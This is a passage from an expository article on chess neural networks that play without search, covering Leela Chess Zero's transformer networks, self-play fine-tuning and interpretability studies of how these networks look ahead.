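The network made surprisingly few illegal moves. In the unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves were with pinned pieces, which must stay put to shield the king, and these occurred in 4 of 342 positions with a pin. It was less reliable at choosing good moves. Its agreement with Stockfish held up in the puzzles, where one move is clearly best, but fell by almost half in ordinary game positions with extra pieces. Low agreement in starting positions is less worrying because several moves there are about equally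 good.

Mészáros and colleagues then had the network play 100 games against each of five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Fischer random, where its rating fell by about 240 points relative to the same five opponents. The Fischer random games began only after Stockfish had played ten moves for each side, so the drop can't come from the strange starting position alone. In Horde, a variant where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network finished last, though it won 107 of 500 games.

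On Lichess, where it played both people and programs, the network was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Fischer random. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that its rating did not fall because people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, and so play worse in Fischer random too, while Stockfish calculates in both games. This explanation fits the tournament result, though the Lichess ratings for the two games again come from separate pools.

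Their network was also much weaker than the one Ruoss and colleagues built. It solved 58.8 percent of ordinary puzzles, and its rating of 1550 was slightly below the average Lichess player's. A stronger network might play unfamiliar positions better, but the 9M network did worse in Fischer random even though it was trained on the values of every move, which suggests that better labels alone would not be enough.

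## Leela Chess Zero's networks played without search, 2024 to 2026

The networks of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) learned from Leela's own searches, in a loop like AlphaZero's, whereas ChessBench's networks learned from Stockfish's searches. The project began in January 2018, and volunteers generate the training games on their own computers. By June 2025 Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself, over 50 times as many as AlphaZero. Anyone can download the networks and run them with or without search, so researchers can measure the search gap in networks much stronger than AlphaZero's.

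### Leela's T82 network with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues entered a Leela network called T82 in the tournament in which they tested AlphaZero and their own networks:

| Version | Network runs per move | T82's rating | T82's puzzles solved | AlphaZero's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1 | 2292 ± 16 | 88.6% | 1777 |
| Value alone | about 30 | 2418 ± 16 | 95.9% | 1992 |
| 400 simulations | up to 400 | 2858 ± 20 | 99.6% | 2470 |

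T82's policy was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's. It was about as strong as ChessBench's largest network (2299), although it ran only once per move, compared with about 30 times for the ChessBench network. T82's value network was 119 points stronger than the ChessBench network. With 400 simulations, Leela was 147 points stronger than the version of Stockfish that had labelled the ChessBench positions. The comparison slightly favours Leela, because its networks also receive the last few positions and can detect repetitions.

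Search still added 566 points to T82's policy and 440 to its value network, compared with 693 and 478 for AlphaZero. T82 was a much better network than AlphaZero's, but the gap between playing with and without search shrank only a little because the better network also improved the search.

Ruoss and colleagues described T82 as a convolutional network, which is probably a mistake. Lc0's download page, *Best Networks*, lists it as T82-768x15x24h, where "24h" means 24 attention heads, a component of transformers. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) also describes it as a transformer, with about 109 million weights. The difference matters because Leela's convolutional networks were much weaker without search.

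### One token for each square

In a convolutional network, each layer lets a square use information only from the squares around it. According to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven layers to reach a1, although a bishop covers the distance in one move. Leela's older networks often missed ideas that involve distant squares, such as several pieces lined up behind one another.

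Leela's developers switched to a transformer design later called Chessformer. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) described one version, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) described a later one. A Chessformer reads the position as 64 tokens (the units of a transformer's input), one for each square, whereas ChessBench's networks read it as a line of 77 characters. Each of the 64 tokens records what stands on its square now and what stood there in the previous seven positions.

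In every layer, each square then collects information from all the others. How much square i takes from square j depends on a score:

score(i, j) = (q(i) · k(j)) / √d + b(i, j)

Here q(i) and k(j) are lists of d numbers that the network computes from the contents of the two squares. Their dot product is large when the contents of j matter to i. The bias b(i, j) depends on where the squares lie on the board. The network turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by computing e^score for each square and dividing each result by their sum.

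Monroe and colleagues give the example of a white rook on c1 and a pinned black knight on c5. The product picks out important pieces, and the bias picks out squares a rook's move away. With made-up scores, and only three squares to choose from, the rook's square would take this much from each:

| Square | Product | Bias | Weight without the bias | Weight with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c5, black knight | 2 | 2 | 47% | 84% |
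| d8, black queen | 2 | −1 | 47% | 4% |
| c3, empty | 0 | 2 | 6% | 11% |

A layer of the largest Chessformer in the 2026 paper runs 32 of these calculations, called heads, side by side. For each head, the network computes all 64 × 64 biases from a compressed description of the whole board, so the biases change with the position. For example, one head's biases follow many kinds of move, but in an endgame they follow the king's. The 2024 version learned a fixed set of numbers for each pair of squares.

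The heads learn to follow the pieces' moves in training, but imperfectly. The Lc0 project found a head that links each square to the enemy pieces that can move there, but in one position it linked f6 to a knight on d4, which can't reach f6. Both a knight and a bishop could move to f6, so the head probably used a shortcut and picked out any knight or bishop that stood a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away. That included the knight on d4, which is a bishop's move from f6. KnightCap and Giraffe got their attack information from exact code, while a Chessformer has to learn an approximation.

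### Learning from the search's distribution of moves

Generating games takes more computation than any other part of AlphaZero's method, so Monroe and colleagues reused games that Leela had already played. A 100-million-weight transformer had chosen the moves, searching 600 positions per move. The new network learned to predict each game's result and the share of the search that went to each possible move.

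These labels contain more than the best move, which may explain why Leela's policies are so strong. The ChessBench network trained only on best moves finished about 250 points behind those trained on values. Monroe and colleagues' policy trailed their value network by only 92 points, though the two projects also differed in many other ways.

### Stronger with less computation

Monroe and colleagues repeated the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues had run, with 200 games per pair of programs, and fixed the rating of ChessBench's largest network at 2299. They counted 20 legal moves per position when estimating the cost of the value networks:

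| Network | Weights | Chosen by | Calculations per move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer | 191 million | Policy | 7.6 billion | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% |
| Chessformer | 191 million | Value | 152 billion | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% |
| Leela, convolutional | 195 million | Policy | 12.5 billion | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% |
| Leela, convolutional | 195 million | Value | 249 billion | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% |
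| ChessBench | 9 million | Value | 14.2 billion | 2044 ± 42 | 86.2% |
| ChessBench | 270 million | Value | 427 billion | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% |

The Chessformer's policy finished 75 points above the largest ChessBench network while using a fifty-sixth of the computation. The margins of error are wide, but the 2024 version had also finished ahead of that network, with a rating of 2347 after 1,000 games against it.

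The Chessformer and the convolutional network have almost the same number of weights, yet the Chessformer was 278 points stronger by policy and 298 by value. Lc0 had measured a similar lead of 270 points between the policies of two such networks, and its history of the networks in between helps to show where the points came from:

| Network | Date | Main change | Calculations per position | Policy lead over the convolutional network |
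|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT1 | August 2022 | Transformer | 5.6 billion | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | Biases computed from the board, more heads | 4.0 billion | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | More heads, better input layer | 4.2 billion | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | Nearly twice as many weights | 7.6 billion | +270 |

Switching to a transformer cut the computation by more than half but added almost no strength. Most of the gain in strength came from adapting the transformer to the chessboard and then making it larger.

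A controlled test by Monroe and colleagues supports this. They trained small networks on the same data and changed only how the networks represented the squares' places on the board. The baseline network learned one set of numbers for each square. Biases based on the distance and direction between two squares added 40 points, and biases computed from the board added 83, each plus or minus 18. A network with computed biases and 2.5 million weights was about as strong as the baseline, which had 3.7 million.

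The comparison with ChessBench is harder to interpret because the networks also learned from different positions and labels. Monroe and colleagues attribute part of ChessBench's weakness to a position encoding that weakens the link between characters far apart in the line of text, so two opposite corners of the board interact least even though they share a diagonal. But Ruoss and colleagues write that they used learned encodings, which needn't have this effect.

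Even so, weak network design probably caused part of the search gap, since a better design added about half as many points to the policy as 400 simulations had added to T82's policy.

Design is harder to blame for the failures of the 1990s. Monroe and Chalmers also trained a Chessformer with six million weights, whose policy is rated 2105 on a scale that puts the largest ChessBench network at 2299. It needs 214 million calculations per move, so a 200 MHz Pentium Pro could have played a move in about a second, optimistically assuming one calculation per clock cycle. But training the network would have been impossible. It learned from 53 million games of roughly 200 positions each, and producing those games took about six trillion runs of a much larger network, at 600 runs per position.

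### The Chessformer inside the full engine

Monroe and colleagues then put the Chessformer and the convolutional network into the same Leela engine and gave both the same time. They set the time so that the engine with the convolutional network would search about 160,000, 320,000 or 640,000 positions in a whole game, which takes roughly 8, 16 or 32 seconds on their hardware:

| Positions per game | Won, drawn, lost by the Chessformer | Elo gain |
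|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 846 – 931 – 223 | 112 ± 7 |
| 320,000 | 806 – 1,008 – 186 | 111 ± 7 |
| 640,000 | 779 – 1,031 – 190 | 105 ± 7 |

For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points between versions 16 and 17, after 14 months of development.

The Chessformer's lead was more than twice as large without search. One reason is that about half of the games with search ended in draws, and another is probably that search corrected many of the weaker network's mistakes. The lead of Braun's larger final network over the smaller one also shrank slightly with more search, from 417 points at 10,000 simulations per move to 378 at 100,000, though the margins of error are wider than the difference.

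With earlier networks of the same design, Leela won three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship ahead of Stockfish. It won a knockout cup in January 2023, beating Stockfish 8.5–7.5 in the final, and two tournaments of about 40 engines in 2024. These events were too short to establish which engine is stronger. Stockfish has won every 100-game final of the championship since the summer of 2020, and it beat Leela 12.5–11.5 in the cup final of November 2026.

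### Why imitating a search may be the wrong training

All the searchless networks so far learned to imitate a search, either Stockfish's or Leela's. In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues argued that this is the wrong goal for a network that will play without search.

One problem is that the networks are trained to predict the share of the search that each move received, and this is only a rough guide to which move wins most often without search. Suppose a sacrifice wins only if five exact moves follow. An engine that searches again at every turn will probably find them, so its labels favour the sacrifice. A network that plays alone may miss one of them and lose, so it would do better with a simpler move that keeps a small advantage. Another study of Leela's networks found positions where the middle layers favoured a winning move but the last layers overrode it.

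The training positions are also a poor match for those a network reaches when it plays without search. They come from games between programs that searched, and a network playing alone makes different mistakes. NeuroChess had the same problem with grandmaster games.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to fix both problems by letting the network play itself without search. They started from BT4, which has the same dimensions and puzzle accuracy as the 191-million-weight Chessformer, and they took the two to be the same network. At each turn the program picked a move at random according to the policy's probabilities, and the value output judged the result:

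A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

v(s) is the expected score, from 0 to 1, for the side to move before the move, and v(s′) is the expected score for the opponent afterwards. If the network expects 0.50 before the move and gives the opponent 0.35 after it, A is 0.65 − 0.50 = +0.15, and training makes the move more likely. A negative A makes it less likely. This is temporal-difference learning again, as in TD-Gammon, but it starts from a very strong network.

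The method can go wrong when the network stops playing a good move altogether, because training then gives it no chance to learn that the move is good. Miłosz and colleagues added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network had rated highly. Without it, the network put 99.9 percent of its probability on a single four-ply opening sequence. Training took 2,000 steps and used about two million positions.

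### Better at puzzles, no stronger at chess

The table compares the original network with some of the trained versions. The hard puzzles have a Lichess rating of at least 2400, and the last column gives each version's score in 1,000 games against the original:

| Version | Puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Rating change | Score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | 60.0% | – | – |
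| Self-play with the penalty | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 ± 8 | 51.9% |
| Self-play without the penalty | 94.1% | 60.5% | +10 ± 8 | 50.2% |
| Self-play with a bonus for varied moves | 94.9% | 62.3% | −6 ± 8 | 49.3% |
| Trained only on puzzle solutions | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 ± 9 | 22.0% |

After self-play with the penalty, the network failed about a sixth fewer puzzles and was about as strong as before. The best version gained 17 points, but Miłosz and colleagues caution that they picked it from many versions and trained each only once. Correcting the targets and the positions recovered very little of the several hundred points that search adds, although a longer training run might recover more.

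Self-play mostly corrected mistakes in which the original network had already ranked the right move highly. When the original network chose a wrong move in a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71 percent of the time, and training corrected 29 percent of those cases. Training corrected none of the 390 cases in which the original network gave the right move a probability below 5 percent.

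Deep tactics remained difficult. The original network's success at finding forced mates fell steadily with their length:

| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Self-play with the penalty raised the share of mates in four solved to 81.4 percent. The original network solved 77.2 percent of mates in four and 58.0 percent of mates in five. If the position after the first move of a mate in five is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, the original network found that first move about 75 percent of the time (58.0 / 77.2). A search finds these mates by playing them out, so the drop from mates in four to mates in five is good evidence that searchless networks lack tactical depth.

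But tactical skill alone doesn't make a strong player. The version trained on puzzle solutions cut its puzzle failures almost in half but scored only 22 percent against the original network. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the poor result to training on a fixed set of outside positions instead of positions from the network's own games. The puzzles themselves may have made it worse, since they always have a winning move, and a network that studies only puzzles never learns when a tempting sacrifice fails.

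Puzzle scores also don't reliably predict ratings across networks with different training. T82's policy and ChessBench's 9M network solved almost the same share of the puzzles, 88.6 and 88.9 percent, but T82's policy was rated 267 points higher. Its rating was level with that of the 270M network, which solved 95.4 percent.

Some of the 258 lost points may still have come from tactical blunders, because puzzles don't test whether a player notices the opponent's threats.

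Other positions depend on judgement that even a deep search can lack. In one game that Monroe and Chalmers describe, Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break, and drew. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still scored the position as 7 pawns in its own favour. Monroe and Chalmers' largest Chessformer, without any search, put the chance of a draw at 76 percent and gave the only drawing move a probability of 93 percent. They chose the example to show the network at its best, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It does show that a network can correctly judge a position that an engine with far greater tactical depth misjudges, so overlooked tactics can't account for all the differences between the two.

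## What Leela's network works out in a single pass

A network that finds a mate in four without search may recognise the position because it trained on many like it. It may also work through some of the moves inside its layers, which would give it some tactical depth without search. Game results can't distinguish these possibilities, so several researchers have studied what Leela's networks compute between the input and the chosen move.

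### How far ahead BT4 finds a mate

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, the network that Miłosz and colleagues later fine-tuned. They tested its policy, without search, on 20,000 Lichess puzzles for each length of mate up to four moves and on 5,000 mates in five:

| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
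| Plies to mate | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Puzzles solved | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

Miłosz and colleagues got almost the same figure for mates in four on this network, but only 58.0 percent for mates in five. Chance accounts for only a point or so of the difference between the two studies on mates in five, so they probably chose their puzzles or counted solutions differently.

BT4 finds many tactics, but it doesn't behave like a search. A five-ply search solves every mate in three and can only estimate the outcome of longer ones, while BT4's accuracy slips a little at every length. It missed about 80 of the 20,000 mates in one, all of which a program could find by trying each legal move and checking whether the game is over.

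### A move two plies ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs that a Leela network uses information about its own later moves. They studied the policy of T82, which was about as strong as ChessBench's largest network in the 2024 tournament. They first retrained it slightly to ignore the previous positions of the game, so that they could alter a position without inventing a history for it.

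The puzzles came from a set of 900,000 on Lichess, filtered to keep the ones most likely to need calculation. A Leela network with only 390,000 weights had to give each of the solver's correct moves a probability of 10 percent or less, while the larger network T82 had to give each at least 50 percent. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles, or one in forty, met these conditions. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and a white rook gives mate on h4.

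For each puzzle the researchers then found a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that ruined T82's move but hardly affected the small network. The test had three steps:

1. Run T82 on the original board and on the altered one, and store the numbers that each layer computes for each square.
2. Run the original board again, but replace the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
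3. Measure how far the winning move's log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall.

A large fall means that the network depended on the information on that square at that layer. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the square the first move goes to (g6 in the example) mattered most in the last layers. In between, h4, where the rook lands two plies later, accounted for an outsized share of the effect. About two-thirds of the way through the network, replacing the numbers on the destination square of that later move cut the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 to 13 percent. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle cut them by only 0.55 on average, enough to take 50 percent to 37.

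The information also has to get from h4 to g6, and Jenner and colleagues found an attention head in a late layer that often carries it. Blocking this head's connection between the two squares, one of about 1.5 million such connections in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a smaller effect.

Other heads each follow the moves of one type of piece. Out of 360 heads, the researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If a rook makes the later move, the rook heads could work out what the rook attacks from its new square. The researchers tested this on puzzles whose solutions continue past the third ply. They blocked the heads for the piece that made the later move from carrying information out of its new square, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of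 the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that tries to read a fact out of a network's internal numbers. This one predicts where the solver's second move will land. It gives each square y a score

score(y) = (U · h(y)) · (V · h(t))

where t is the square the first move goes to, h(y) and h(t) are the network's lists of numbers for the two squares, and U and V are matrices the probe learns. The scores have the same form as the products inside an attention head. On puzzles held out from its training, the probe picked the right square 92 percent of the time. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of T82 with random weights managed 15 percent.

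The probe's accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe might compute the later move from the network's extensive information about attacked squares and exposed kings, even if T82 never does. The replacement tests avoid this problem because they change what the network plays.

The choice of puzzles limits how far the result generalises. In 83 percent of the chosen puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square the solver has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 percent of the original puzzles. In the other 17 percent of the chosen puzzles, the effects were weaker, and the special connection mattered less than the head's other connections combined. Jenner and colleagues claim only that T82 uses lookahead in some positions.

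### Longer lines and a choice between two

Cruz (2025) continued these tests on the same retrained version of T82 in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Replacing the numbers on the square of the fifth ply also lowered the winning move's log odds in most kinds of puzzle. Probes could still predict the seventh ply better than chance, but much less accurately than the third.

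The effect was strong when the opponent had just captured on the square the solver had moved to, and weak when the solver was about to recapture on the square of the opponent's last move. The same head helped carry the information back from the third and fifth plies. It mattered more in puzzles that end in mate, while another head mattered more in the rest. These patterns repeat at different distances, which Cruz takes as a sign of a general mechanism rather than one learned separately for each ply.

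Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares lines. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles where T82 gave each of two good first moves a probability of around one half. Disturbing the square of the later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as would be expected if it weighed the two lines against each other.

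A very good pattern matcher might also behave this way. The network may have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4, without representing the position after the pawn takes the knight. Disturbing h4 would then hurt the sacrifice just as much. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't settle which explanation is right. They do establish that information about a likely later move affects the choice of the current one.

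### Winning moves that the last layer drops

If T82 can look ahead, it is odd that it fails so many short puzzles. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that in some of them a middle layer prefers the winning move and the finished network doesn't. They used the original T82, which also receives the previous seven positions. To see what the network would play after any given layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and ran the policy output on what remained. They then played these cut-down policies against one another:

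| Layers used | 0 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 351 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

The last layer alone adds almost 600 rating points. The middle layers' low ratings don't prove that they contain little chess knowledge, because they weren't trained to feed the policy output directly.

Sandmann and colleagues applied almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues to the Lichess puzzles and found 23,601 that T82 solves and 8,648 that it "forgets". A puzzle counts as forgotten if the winning move is the top choice after some earlier layer but not at the end, and if T82 plays the rest of the solution confidently once the first move is made. In 68 percent of the forgotten puzzles, T82 chose a quiet move, one with no capture or check, although 87 percent of the solutions involve a sacrifice.

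In one puzzle the solution is a queen sacrifice on b1. After 14 layers the network gave the sacrifice a probability of 57 percent and a pawn move 9 percent. The last layer brought both to about 36 percent, with the pawn move ahead by a tenth of a percentage point.

The same sacrifice was the top choice after the first layer, with 63 percent, probably because it is a capture and the early layers favour captures of all kinds. So a winning move that shows up in an early layer may be a lucky guess. To check, the researchers repeated the lookahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar patterns. They then selected 2,068 of these puzzles in which the tests had detected lookahead and the winning move still ranked first after 14 layers. When they blocked Jenner's special connection, the move lost first place in 30 percent of them, compared with 10 percent when they blocked all the head's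 other connections. Blocking a similar connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44 percent. Sandmann and colleagues regard these as lower bounds, since the information has other routes. In the remaining puzzles, lookahead has not been shown to produce the answer.

They suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To measure this they borrowed terms from the hand-written evaluator of Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats, and computed each layer's average preference:

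preference = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)], summed over all legal moves m

Here π(m) is the layer's probability for move m, and c is the term's value in centipawns. A policy that gives 70 percent to a move worth +20 and 30 percent to one worth −50 has a preference of −1. Early and middle layers favoured attacking the enemy king and making threats, while later layers favoured protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

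The researchers then worked out which change to the network's internal numbers would most reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, and applied it after the 14th layer. With this change, T82 solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Its score on the 10,000 puzzles from the ChessBench study rose from 88.6 to 92.5 percent, as it gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. Random changes of the same kind had much less effect.

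Those figures also indicate that about two-fifths of T82's tactical failures came from forgetting. T82 failed about 1,140 of the 10,000 puzzles. The change fixed 62.4 percent of the forgotten ones and 34.4 percent of those where no layer had ranked the winning move first, 519 in total. For those rates to produce that total, about 450 of the failures must have been forgotten puzzles.

It is unclear whether the adjusted network would play better chess. Sandmann and colleagues tested it only on puzzles, and avoiding sacrifices is sensible in most positions. Solving more puzzles doesn't necessarily mean playing better, as Miłosz and colleagues' puzzle-trained network shows. Part of the gain may also come from a preference for captures and checks, though Sandmann and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it doesn't explain the whole effect.

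The forgotten puzzles weaken one objection to training a searchless network on search results, that the search might produce wrong labels. The researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training data on these puzzles, and the winning move received 93 percent of the visits on average. The labels would therefore have been right if the positions had come up in training. But T82 already correctly predicts how the line continues in these puzzles, which makes them easier for a search.

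Evaluating positions one ply ahead exposes most of the mistakes. In 97 percent of forgotten puzzles, T82's value output rates the position after the winning move above the position after the move it chose. It puts the solver's chance of winning at 22 percent before the winning move and 76 percent after it. This helps explain why T82's value network did better than its policy on the ChessBench puzzles.

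### A missed mate in one

The same caution shows up in BT4. Lin and colleagues traced its computation with a different method. For each part of each layer, they trained a simpler stand-in that represents the part's output as a sum of a few features. A feature is a pattern that is active only on certain squares, such as "an opposing knight stands here" or "an opposing rook defends this square". Each stand-in has 16,384 features and uses 30 of them per square. The researchers then strengthened or removed features in the real network and observed the effect on move probabilities.

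In one position White can mate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, which a bishop on d3 supports. BT4 gave this move 28.8 percent and preferred a pawn capture, with 35.8 percent. The table shows how the probability of the mate changed:

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block three features from carrying the bishop's control of h7 | 23.4% |
| Push the same three features strongly in the opposite direction | 0.7% |
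| Mark h7 as defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 | 91.7% |
| Remove the feature that marks the g2 pawn | 90.6% |

So BT4 does combine the facts that the bishop covers h7 and the rook doesn't. The g2 pawn's influence is surprising because the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. It protects White's queen on h3, and Lin and colleagues conclude that with the queen safe, the network gives less weight to moving it. This fits the results for T82, but this evidence comes from one position that the researchers picked, and the stand-ins only approximate the network's layers.

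They also traced a mate in two with the same moves as in Jenner's example. While BT4 evaluated the knight sacrifice on g6, features for a rook attack were active on h4, and a late layer passed that information back to g6. Jenner and colleagues had found much the same thing in T82 using different methods.

Across many positions, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features that most influenced each of BT4's top two moves. About 7 percent of the combined features appeared in both sets, and under 2 percent did when the network strongly preferred one move. BT4 therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel, which doesn't require looking ahead along any of them.

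### Lookahead without checking every reply

To prove a forced mate, a search must check every defence. If the defender has r legal replies at each turn, a mate in N moves has r^(N−1) lines to check. A mate in five has 81 lines with three replies each time and about 1.5 million with 35. The experiments on T82 found traces of one or two lines, in positions where the opponent's replies were mostly obvious.

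The evidence was weakest for the opponent's replies. When the reply landed on a square that the other moves didn't use, neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found that disturbing that square had much effect, although Cruz's probes could partly predict the move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter. But a minimax search has to find the opponent's best replies as well as the player's own best moves, and nobody has shown that these networks find those replies in general.

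The number of layers also limits how far the networks can calculate. If each step of a calculation takes a layer, T82 and BT4 can carry out 15 steps in a row. Nobody knows how many plies that allows, because a single layer might handle both a familiar capture and the recapture. Adding layers may not help, since ChessBench's networks gained little from having more than eight when their total number of weights stayed the same.

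Search removes this limit by running the network again on new positions. With 400 simulations, Leela can run its 15 layers up to 400 times, and the results of earlier passes can determine which position it evaluates next. That allows up to 6,000 layers of computation in sequence, and another 6,000 if there is time to double the simulations.

The large tests all used puzzles, which leave out the opponent's threats. BT4 can detect such threats at least sometimes. In one of Lin and colleagues' traces, it found a threat of mate on h7 and brought a knight back to stop it.
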